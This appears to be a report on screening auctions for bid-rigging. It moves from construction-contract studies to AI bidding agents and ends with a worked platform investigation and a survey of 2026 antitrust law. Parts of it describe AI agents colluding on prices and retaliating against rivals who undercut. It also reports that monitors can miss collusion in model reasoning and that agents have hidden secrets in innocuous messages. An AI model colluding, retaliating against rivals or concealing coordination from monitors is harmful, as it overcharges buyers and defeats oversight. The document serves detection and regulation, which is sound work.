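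They tested both conditions on 138 contracts to seal road surfaces in Minnesota and the Dakotas between 1994 and 1998. They predicted each bid from the firm's distance to the site, its workload, its experience in the state, and its rivals' distances and spare capacity. The unexplained part of the bid is called the residual. If two firms met in n auctions and their residuals have a correlation of r, the test statistic is

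z = √(n − 3) × ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

For independent bidders, z falls outside −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. Firms 2 and 4 met 67 times and had a correlation of −0.52, which gives a z of −4.66. The negative correlation means that one firm tended to bid high when the other bid low, which could happen if one was bidding to lose.

Of the 23 pairs tested, four failed the independence test, when chance alone would produce about one failure. Firms 2 and 5 failed the exchangeability test, and the owners of both had been punished for bid rigging in the 1980s.

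A strict correction for 23 tests would divide the 5% threshold by 23. Only two of the four pairs would still fail the independence test: firms 2 and 4, and firms 1 and 2. Firms 2 and 5 would pass the exchangeability test. But Bajari and Ye chose partly on practical grounds. They set aside firms 1 and 2, which worked in different submarkets and rarely bid in the same auctions, and kept firms 2 and 5, which often bid in the same auctions.

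They then asked two experienced contractors what profit margins were normal in the business. If either remaining pair had been colluding, margins would have been far higher than the contractors thought plausible. The probability of competition came out close to 1, so even the z of −4.66 probably didn't indicate a cartel.

Missing cost data can also produce false alarms. Bajari and Ye's first model left out experience in the state, and many pairs of firms failed. They described the pattern to contractors, who immediately pointed out that firms need to know each state's rules. A platform that screens AI agents should show its results to people who know what the agents' work costs.

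The correction for testing many pairs of agents becomes stricter as the market grows. With 30 agents there are 435 pairs, so about 22 would fail by chance at the 5% level. A strict correction raises the cutoff for z from 1.96 to about 3.86. For two agents that have met 67 times, this raises the smallest correlation that counts as suspicious from 0.24 to 0.45, so the screen will miss more real collusion.

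These tests also need costs that vary. Bajari and Ye proved that if the observable influences on costs never change, a market where only some bidders collude can look exactly like a competitive one. Task auctions should rarely have this problem because their costs vary widely.

### Combining screens with machine learning

Investigators can also calculate many screens and use an algorithm to learn which combinations indicate collusion. *On suspicious tracks* (2023) does this for railway contracts, with screens based on figures such as the average bid, the highest bid and the spread of the losing bids.

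Huber and Imhof published an early version of this method in 2019. According to *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (Wallimann, Imhof and Huber, 2020), the 2019 version used lasso, a form of regression that drops weak predictors, and an average of several other methods, including random forests and neural networks. It dealt only with cartels that included every bidder. When some bidders are honest, their bids make the pattern of collusion harder to detect.

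In *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats*, Imhof and Wallimann (2021) calculated statistical screens for groups of bidders instead of whole auctions. On data from Switzerland, Japan and Italy, their algorithms correctly classified 90% of the groups as collusive or competitive. The most useful predictors were how much a group's bids varied and how evenly they were spaced.

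A new market for AI agents would have trouble copying this method, because the algorithms learn from known cartels. An algorithm trained on construction firms might not recognize collusion among language models. Testing groups of bidders also increases the number of tests, since ten bidders can form 120 groups of three.

### Winning bids with nothing close behind

Low variation is suspicious, and so is a persistent gap between the winning bid and the next lowest. Suppose an agent keeps winning at $9.00 while the next bid is never below $9.30. It could ask for $9.20, win just as often and earn 20 cents more each time. A competing agent should eventually try this, but one whose rivals have agreed to lose may have no need to.

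Chassang and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *Econometrica* in 2022, found this pattern in Japanese public works. They used about 7,000 city auctions and 78,000 national ones, all under the first-price rule. For each bid, they calculated

(own bid − lowest rival bid) / reserve price

The difference between a bid and the lowest competing bid is negative for winners and positive for losers. Under competition, many of these differences should be close to zero, because some auctions are close. Chassang and colleagues found a gap around zero, with few narrow wins or losses.

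The gap was much smaller among bids below 80% of the reserve price, where collusion is less likely. Japan's competition authority investigated four groups of firms in the national data, and for three of them the gap disappeared once the investigation began. The fourth group denied the charges and seems to have continued colluding.

A gap alone doesn't reveal how many bids are collusive, so Chassang and colleagues also calculated the largest share that could be competitive. In the city of Tsuchiura, firms won with 22.6% of their bids, but would have won with 66.2% if they had bid 2% less. For a firm that bid $100 at a cost of c, leaving the bid alone makes sense only if

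0.226 × (100 − c) ≥ 0.662 × (98 − c)

This requires a cost of at least about $97. High costs can therefore explain why the firms didn't bid less, but they make it harder to explain why the firms didn't bid slightly more, because a firm that makes little on a contract has little to lose by bidding higher. If every firm earned a markup of at least 2.5%, at most 40% of the bids could be competitive. Testing only a small increase in bids would have given a limit of 87%.

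This method allows for costs that the investigator can't see and for firms with related costs, so it avoids the main weakness of Bajari and Ye's tests. But it assumes that winning a contract doesn't change a firm's later costs or profits. An AI agent that wants to build a record might bid well below its rivals, which would leave the same gap. The method also depends on the first-price rule. Under the second-price rule, an agent gains nothing by raising a winning bid, so a gap is not suspicious.

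### What happens in a second round

A second round of bidding gives the buyer a more direct test. In Japan's national auctions, the reserve price was secret. If every bid exceeded it, the buyer announced the lowest bid and took new bids from the same firms, typically 30 minutes later.

If the bidders are competing and the two lowest first-round bids differ by less than 1% of the reserve price, the runner-up should overtake the leader in the next round about half the time. It may do so more often, because it knows that it lost narrowly, while the leader doesn't know how close its nearest rival was.

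In their 2014 draft, Kawai and Nakabayashi found that the runner-up overtook the leader in only 56 of 2,160 such auctions, or 2.6%. To check whether the leader just had lower costs, they compared the second and third firms in the same way. The third firm overtook the second in 49% of cases, as one would expect if neither was trying to win. The runner-up also lost by a tiny margin in hundreds of auctions but almost never won by such a margin, which suggests that it knew what the leader would bid.

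The published version of *Detecting Large-Scale Collusion in Procurement Auctions* (Kawai and Nakabayashi, 2022) covers about 42,000 auctions worth $40 billion. It identifies more than 1,000 firms whose bids were inconsistent with competition. Those firms had won about 15,000 contracts, or 37% of the total. According to the draft, the competition authority had brought only four cases against construction firms over these contracts.

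Close auctions can also help show whether bidders who take turns winning are colluding. Taking turns may be innocent, because a firm that has just won a big contract has less capacity for the next one. *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2022) therefore compares firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost. If costs explain the pattern, the two groups should have similar recent records.

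Firms may change their behavior once they learn somebody is screening them. In another study, Kawai and Nakabayashi followed firms after an intervention and found that their bids now passed the test, but other evidence suggested that the firms were still colluding and hiding it. This is why Abrantes-Metz and colleagues want a screen to be costly to avoid even for bidders who know about it. A platform shouldn't treat a clean result as proof of competition, especially after a warning.

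### What changes with AI bidders

Some of this screening is easier when the bidders are AI agents. Abrantes-Metz and colleagues note that investigators can rarely use high prices as a screen, because they seldom know what the competitive price would be. A platform that meters token use can check markups directly. Agents also bid far more often than construction firms, so data accumulates quickly.

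However, AI agents could also produce suspicious patterns for innocent reasons.

| Pattern | Possible innocent cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical bids | Agents on one model add the same markup to the same cost estimate | Compare them with agents on other models |
| Residuals that move together | Agents buy tokens from the same supplier, which changes its price | Add the token price to the model of competitive bids |
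| Isolated winning bids | A new agent bids low to build a record | See whether established agents do the same |
| The same order after a second round | Agents all cut their bids by the same percentage | Compare the second and third bidders as well |

The first cause is realistic, because in Lee's pricing experiment every seller that ran on Gemini opened at the same price. But similar prices can also be a sign of collusion. When Agrawal and colleagues let sellers exchange messages, the sellers' asking prices converged from round to round.

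Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a shared model makes bids move together in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*. They gave each of 20 language models from 19 developers three different prompts, which made 60 agents. The agents bid in simulated first-price auctions for 200 rounds at each of five temperatures, a setting that controls the randomness of a model's output. The researchers then removed the part of each bid that six public features of the order could explain, and calculated how strongly the remaining parts were correlated between agents.

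At a temperature of 0.3, the average correlation was 0.053 between two agents on the same model and 0.0001 between agents on different models. The 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from 0.030 to 0.078, so the effect is real but small. Two agents would have to meet in about 1,400 auctions before a screen could distinguish a correlation of 0.053 from chance, and in more if the screen corrected for multiple tests. A shared model should therefore cause few false alarms in this kind of screen. There may be exceptions, since the correlation reached 0.17 for one developer, which a screen could flag after about 130 auctions.

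The results here also depended on the model of competitive bids. When Xu and colleagues accounted for only two of the six features, the correlation between agents on the same model doubled to 0.110, and agents on different models also appeared slightly correlated, at 0.023. The same-model correlation shrank at higher temperatures and was close to zero at the two highest settings.

### High correlation among ordinary bidders

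Real markets may be much harder to screen than this experiment suggests. Xu and colleagues also studied the auctions in which companies called builders bid to have their block of transactions added to the Ethereum blockchain. Their data covered 24 days, 39 builders and 77,684 bids.

Many pairs of builders had highly correlated residuals, often because one operator was running several identities, which is legal. But the correlations remained high after Xu and colleagues removed the pairs they knew to share an operator. To flag only 5% of the remaining pairs, a screen would need a correlation cutoff of 0.81. If it also excluded pairs that submitted bids at nearly the same time, the cutoff would fall to 0.50. For independent bidders that had met 3,000 times, a cutoff of about 0.03 would be enough.

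More data doesn't solve this problem. Xu and colleagues took the 55 pairs that had met at least 3,000 times and varied how many of each pair's auctions they analyzed. With thirty times as many auctions, the correlation that chance alone could produce fell from 0.15 to 0.03, but the cutoff needed for the real pairs fell only from 0.91 to 0.89.

These cutoffs may not carry over to task auctions. The builders were not language models, and public information left about 45% of the differences between their bids unexplained. A platform that meters costs could probably explain more. Some of the remaining pairs may also have shared an operator or colluded without Xu and colleagues knowing. Still, a platform should set its cutoffs from the ordinary correlation in its own market instead of assuming honest bidders are independent.

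### Counting independent decision-makers

Legal common control and collusion looked the same in the builders' bids, so Xu and colleagues recommend counting a market's independent decision-makers. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares, and based each builder's share on how often it held the leading bid. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized bidders that would produce the same concentration.

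| Way of counting | Bidders | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| By identity | 40 | 0.066 | 15.3 |
| By known operator | 23 | 0.228 | 4.4 |
| By known operator and similar bidding | 20 | 0.278 | 3.6 |

This market had about as much competition as one with four equal bidders, although a buyer who counted names would think it had plenty.

Bids can help find hidden links between identities. A cutoff of 0.80 caught 23 of the 24 pairs that Xu and colleagues knew to share an operator, and flagged about 5% of the other pairs. But the 24 pairs came from only six operators on a single day. At a higher cutoff, grouping by bids alone split one operator's five identities and merged two operators. The method therefore works best as an addition to ownership records.

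The small correlation between agents that share a model suggests that a task auction should usually count them as separate bidders if they have different owners. Agents whose bids come from the same bidding service should count as one bidder. Xu and colleagues also showed that tests of a single bidder's prices can miss coordination, so a platform has to compare bidders with each other.

### Why most flags can be wrong

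Even a good screen will mostly flag innocent bidders if collusion is rare. Suppose a platform screens 1,000 markets, 20 of which are collusive, and the screen detects 80% of the collusive markets and wrongly flags 5% of the competitive ones. It would then flag 16 collusive markets and 49 competitive ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusive | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Competitive | 49 | 931 | 980 |
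| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 flags are correct, so a flag raises the estimated chance of collusion from 2% to about 25%. That is enough to justify an inquiry but not a penalty.

Cutting false alarms would raise the share of correct flags more than detecting more cartels would. If the screen caught all 20 collusive markets, 29% of its flags would be correct. If it still caught 16 but wrongly flagged only 1% of the competitive markets, 62% of its flags would be correct.

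The result also depends heavily on how common collusion is, which nobody knows for AI agents. *A Study of Bid-rigging in Procurement Auctions* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Shimamoto, 2022) estimated that at least about 5% of Indonesia's electronic procurement auctions were noncompetitive, but could not rule out competition in Georgia, Mongolia, Malta or California. At a rate of 5%, the screen in the example would be correct about 46% of the time.

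A second screen can narrow the list. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently of it, it would leave about 13 collusive markets and between two and three competitive ones, so 84% of the remaining flags would be correct. But two screens that rely on the same cost estimates will often make the same mistakes, so the platform would do better to combine screens that use different information, such as a test of residuals and a comparison of first and second rounds.

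Finally, the platform has to decide which flagged markets to investigate first. A market with a 25% chance of collusion and $40,000 of monthly spending should come before one with an 80% chance and $2,000. If collusion overcharged buyers by a fifth of what they spend, the expected loss would be $2,000 a month in the first market and $320 in the second.

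## Responding when a screen flags a group of bidders

Suppose a screen flags four agents, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Elm. A typical software repair costs each of them about $2, but each asks for about $6, and for half a year they have split 1,000 jobs a month almost equally. If the screen is like the one in the earlier example, the chance that they are colluding is only about 25%. The platform should find out why the price is high before it acts, because agents that misjudge the market need better information, while agents that punish undercutting could use that information to watch each other.

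### Checking costs and connections

The platform should start with its own records, which it can check without alerting anyone. A metered cost of $2 may omit the expense of failed jobs. If the agents were paid only for successes, had to pay $5 for each failure and failed one job in five, they would break even at (2 + 5 × 0.2)/0.8 = $3.75. The platform can also check whether bids follow changes in cost. If token prices fall and every agent saves 50 cents a job, competing agents should soon bid about 50 cents less. Bids that don't change are consistent with collusion, but also with a fixed price that nobody has reviewed.

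The platform can then ask who owns each agent, who sets its bids, which model it runs on and where it buys its tokens. It should ask every bidder in the market these questions so that the four don't learn of the inquiry. A common owner would explain the pattern, and the platform could treat the agents as one bidder. A shared token supplier could explain why bids move together, but not why they stay $4 above cost. A shared bidding service is more serious, because it may be using one client's confidential data to set another client's bids.

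### Testing how rivals respond to a lower bid

The simplest replay changes one bid in each old auction and keeps the rest. Over 100 auctions, Alder won 25 jobs at $6 and made a profit of $100. At $5.90 it would have won all 100 and made $390. A competing agent should have tried the lower bid, but the replay can't show whether Alder feared retaliation or never thought of bidding lower.

To investigate a flagged group, the platform can use Tran and Yu's test, which forces one agent to bid less in a copy of the market. It should also run pairs of copies with no forced bid to see how much they differ by chance. Tran and Yu's unchanged copies gave the same answers in 94 to 98% of calls when they ran the models themselves, but in only 23 to 45% of calls through OpenAI's service. The platform would need many more trials in the second case.

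The results should be interpreted differently for a task auction, where the lowest bid takes the whole job. In Tran and Yu's pricing market, the cheaper seller never got all the customers, so a rival could make a 10% cut unprofitable by matching it. The table shows what Alder would gain over six auctions by bidding $5.90 in the first, compared with staying at $6.

| Response of the other three | Alder's gain | Likely meaning |
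|---|---|---|
| They keep asking for $6 | $2.90 | Nobody is enforcing the price |
| They match $5.90 from then on | $2.78 | They follow prices, but too weakly to deter a cut |
| They ask for $2 for five auctions, then return to $6 | −$2.10 | They punish undercutting |
| They undercut in turn and the price stays low | Depends on how fast it falls | Competition has started, or the punishment is permanent |

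The platform should try cuts of several sizes and durations, since some agents may punish only large or repeated cuts. It can also multiply every amount in the copied market by ten. Agents that respond to incentives should raise their bids tenfold, but some of Tran and Yu's trained models kept adding the same half unit to their cost out of habit.

Providers may be unwilling or unable to hand over copies. In a marketplace, several organizations put agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, and none controls the whole. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this arrangement federated governance in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*. The platform should therefore write its right to run tests into those rules before it needs to run any.

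Without copies, the platform can enter its own low bids in randomly chosen real auctions and compare the rivals' next bids with those that follow ordinary auctions. If bids vary by about 60 cents for reasons the platform can't explain, it would need about 63 auctions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a 30-cent response, which would take four days in this market.

### Why written reasoning is weak evidence

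Agents' notes are less reliable than their behavior, though easier to read. In Tran and Yu's pricing tests, GPT-5.2 wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and did retaliate. Several open-weight models wrote about them in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated. When the researchers let traders based on Qwen3-8B exchange messages, most messages proposed acting together, but no trader punished another for defecting.

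Innocent-looking notes don't clear an agent either. Tran and Yu cite work showing that monitors can miss collusion even when they read a model's reasoning. *AI and collusion* (2026), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), mentions an experiment in which agents learned to hide secrets in a harmless-looking message about the weather.

Notes are most useful for choosing which test to run. A message from one agent to another proposing a minimum price is different, because sending it is an act and may be an attempt to reach an agreement.

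### Changing the auction

Most of the evidence on remedies comes from pricing games, and little of it comes from task auctions. Beyond that evidence, the platform has to rely on theory and arithmetic.

**A lower reserve price** limits the damage from collusion but doesn't make collusion harder. If the platform lowers the reserve to $4, the four agents can overcharge by at most $2 instead of $4. But the gain from undercutting shrinks in the same proportion as the profit from colluding. By the formula Keppo and colleagues derived, each agent must still value a dollar in the next auction at 0.74 of a dollar today for collusion to last. Honest bidders lose work if some jobs cost $5, so the platform should set the reserve job by job from its cost records. A published reserve could also become the price that everyone asks for. When Tran and Yu added a price to the prompt, 12 of 19 trained models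 adopted it in place of the price they had learned.

**An independent or in-house bidder** gives the buyer an alternative. If the platform's own agent can do the job for $3 and bids that amount, the four can overcharge by at most $1. In Keppo's pricing game, prices also came closer to competitive levels as the number of sellers rose from three to five. An outside newcomer might leave if the others retaliate, so the platform could guarantee the newcomer some jobs at its own price. Honest bidders will worry that an in-house agent can see their bids, so the platform should lock in its own bid before opening theirs.

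**Less disclosure** makes an undercut harder to notice. Suppose the platform tells each agent only whether it won. With four agents sharing the work, each normally loses three-quarters of its auctions, so an agent would have to lose 11 in a row, which has a 4% chance of happening by luck, before it had good reason to suspect an undercut. The undercutter would gain $31.90 over those 11 auctions, and its rivals would need a price war of 32 auctions to cancel the gain, compared with three if they noticed at once. In Keppo's experiment, prices were much lower when one agent couldn't see its rival's past prices.

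But honest agents need information to learn. Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learning bidders stopped colluding once they learned their rival's bid after each auction, which secrecy would hide. As a compromise, the platform could publish a monthly table of how often each price would have won. An agent could use it to calculate what it would have earned at $5, but not to find out who undercut it or when. Nobody seems to have tested this on language models, so the platform should try it on copies of the agents first.

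**Larger, less frequent lots** work only if agents doubt that they will meet again. Interest hardly matters, because even at 20% a year a dollar next month is worth 98 cents today. But suppose there is a one-in-three chance each month that the current bidders will be replaced by new models that won't retaliate over past auctions. With monthly auctions, a dollar in the next auction is then worth about 67 cents, too little to sustain the threat of retaliation. With daily auctions it is worth 99 cents. Larger lots would be harder for small providers to afford. At the earlier deposit of $7 a job, a month's work would require $7,000 up front, and if that drove honest bidders away, prices could rise.

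**Varied groups of bidders** have better experimental support. Keppo and colleagues found that differences in goals, data or learning method reduced prices, but a difference in model size did not. They also cite research on fuel retailers in which pricing software raised margins only when all the local competitors used it. A platform should get variety by adding bidders, not by limiting how many can bid. If it had 12 agents and tried to break up groups by inviting a random four to each auction, the average competitive price in the earlier example with costs between zero and $1 would rise from 15 to 40 cents.

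**Limits on shared models** do not seem worth the higher prices they could cause. According to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the global market for AI agents in May 2026. Suppose eight of ten bidders use models from these three companies, and the other two use models from two different developers. Allowing one bidder per developer would cut the field from ten to five and raise the average competitive price from 18 to 33 cents. The benefit is doubtful, because Lee found no clear difference overall between sellers on the same model and sellers on different ones.

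An easier step is to add an instruction against collusion to the auction's rules. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to such an instruction, and the CMA suggests similar constraints for businesses that use language models to set prices. However, a provider can still give its own agent different instructions.

### The law in late 2026

High prices alone don't break US federal law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, so agents that separately learn not to undercut each other probably don't violate it. The harder cases involve a hub, a company that connects competitors who never speak to one another.

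US appeals courts have reached different results on hotel-pricing software. In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a complaint about Las Vegas hotels in *Gibson v. Cendyn*. On July 29, 2026, the Third Circuit revived a complaint about Atlantic City hotels in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars*. According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), the Third Circuit was the first federal appeals court to let such a claim go forward.

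According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), the allegations that mattered were that the hotels gave current, nonpublic data to a common platform, understood that their competitors were doing the same, and followed the platform's recommendations at a very high rate. The plaintiffs still have to prove this, and a criminal case would also require proof of an agreement beyond reasonable doubt.

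The settlement with RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents, shows what US enforcers want from a hub. Under the terms in the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025):

- When the software recommends a rent, it may generally use only public data and the landlord's own nonpublic data.
- RealPage may train its models on landlords' nonpublic data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases.
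- RealPage may not stop landlords from overriding a recommendation, and each landlord must set its own terms for accepting recommendations automatically.
- A monitor will check compliance for three years, or longer if the government extends the term.

A judge approved the settlement in 2026. WSOC-TV reported that it involved no admission of wrongdoing and that North Carolina's own case continued. The Department says the right limits depend on the industry, so a 12-month delay based partly on the length of leases may not suit repairs that take ten minutes.

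California's AB 325 covers pricing software in any industry. *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 16729* (2026) bans using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy, and also bans coercing others to adopt its recommendations. Alston & Bird (2025) note that the law doesn't define coercion, though legislative materials suggest it includes penalizing a firm for declining a recommended price. A shared tool can fall under the law even if it uses only public data about competitors. According to Morgan Lewis' *California's Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026), plaintiffs also no longer have to allege facts that rule out independent action, which makes it easier to begin a case based on parallel prices.

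New York goes further, but only for residential rents. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 340-B*, a landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents on the advice of software that collects and analyzes data from two or more landlords has made an unlawful agreement. Companies that operate or license such software can also be liable. The law doesn't cover task auctions, but it shows how a legislature could remove the need to prove that competitors agreed.

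Mondaq's *Europe Steps Up Antitrust Enforcement Against Algorithmic Pricing* describes the EU case *Eturas*, which established that firms can collude unlawfully through a shared IT system without an explicit agreement. Firms can protect themselves by publicly distancing themselves from the collusion or reporting it.

The CMA also warns that sharing sensitive information through a common algorithm can be illegal, and that a company that supplies pricing advice can be liable along with its clients. The CMA can sometimes use a market investigation to address coordinated prices even without a common understanding between the firms. In March 2026 it opened a case against Hilton, IHG and Marriott that also covers their data supplier, CoStar, according to TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law*.

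### One provider serving competing firms

Suppose one provider runs bidding agents for two competing repair firms. If it uses each firm's confidential costs to set the other's bids, and both firms know this, the arrangement closely resembles the one alleged in Atlantic City. It may look worse, because the hotels could reject a recommended price, while a client whose agent submits bids on its own has no chance to reject them.

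A US federal case looks much weaker if the provider keeps the firms' data separate and the firms share only the base model. In California, the agents might still count as a common pricing algorithm if they use data about competitors, but the plaintiff would have to show a conspiracy or coercion. A provider that charges clients extra for overriding its bids would be taking a risk.

Responsibility is least settled when agents learn to punish undercutting without any pooled data or human plan. The firms gain from the high price but may not know why it is high. The provider may have trained the agents only to make a profit, and the developer of the base model may not know about the auction. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says businesses are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal. That guidance concerns consumer law and doesn't settle whether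 agents can form an unlawful understanding that no person shares. *Eturas* raises a related problem, because an agent may read a message about prices that its owner never sees.

The auction platform could also become a hub, since it holds every bidder's costs and bids. Publishing old, combined statistics is much safer than telling each bidder to ask for $6.

### A worked decision

The platform deals with its four agents in order of cost and disruption.

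1. **Records.** The four pay no penalty for failure, and their bids stayed at $6 when token prices fell. The platform finds no innocent explanation.
2. **Questions to all bidders.** Alder and Birch have different owners but use the same bidding provider. Cedar and Elm have their own software.
3. **Copies.** After one bid of $5.90, Alder and Birch ask for $2 for five auctions and then return to $6. Cedar doesn't react. Elm's owner can't supply a copy.
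4. **Low bids in real auctions.** Alder and Birch retaliate again, and Elm doesn't.

Suppose this kind of retaliation appears in 60% of colluding groups and 5% of innocent ones. The chance that Alder and Birch are colluding then rises from 25% to 80%. If the tests had found nothing, it would have fallen to 12%. These error rates are invented, and nobody yet knows the real ones for commercial agents.

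The platform sets a $4 reserve price on ordinary repairs for 30 days and a higher one for jobs that its records show are expensive. It also stops announcing individual bids. Buyers save up to $2,000 a month, and an honest agent with a cost of $2 can still make $2 a job. Nobody's reputation score changes. Suspending all four bidders would be too harsh. Two of them didn't retaliate, there is still a one-in-five chance that the other two are innocent, and buyers would lose most of their bidders.

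The platform asks the shared provider for its data logs. If the logs show that the provider used one client's costs to bid for the other, the platform can treat Alder and Birch as one bidder, impose the penalty in its rules and refer the case to a competition authority. If the agents learned to retaliate on their own, the platform can require the provider to retrain them, but it should not fine the two owners for an agreement unless it can show they made one.

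Each owner receives the test results and the reasons for the measure, and has ten days to appeal to a reviewer who works on neither the screen nor the in-house bidder. The owners may need their rivals' bids to challenge the findings, but those bids would also help them monitor each other. The platform therefore shows the bids only to an independent expert, who can repeat the tests at an owner's request. Cedar's owner proves that Cedar keeps no memory of past auctions and was set to ask $6 for every ordinary repair, whatever the cost, so the reviewer drops Cedar from the case. If the reviewer hasn't ruled on Alder and Birch by the thirtieth day, the temporary reserve price expires.
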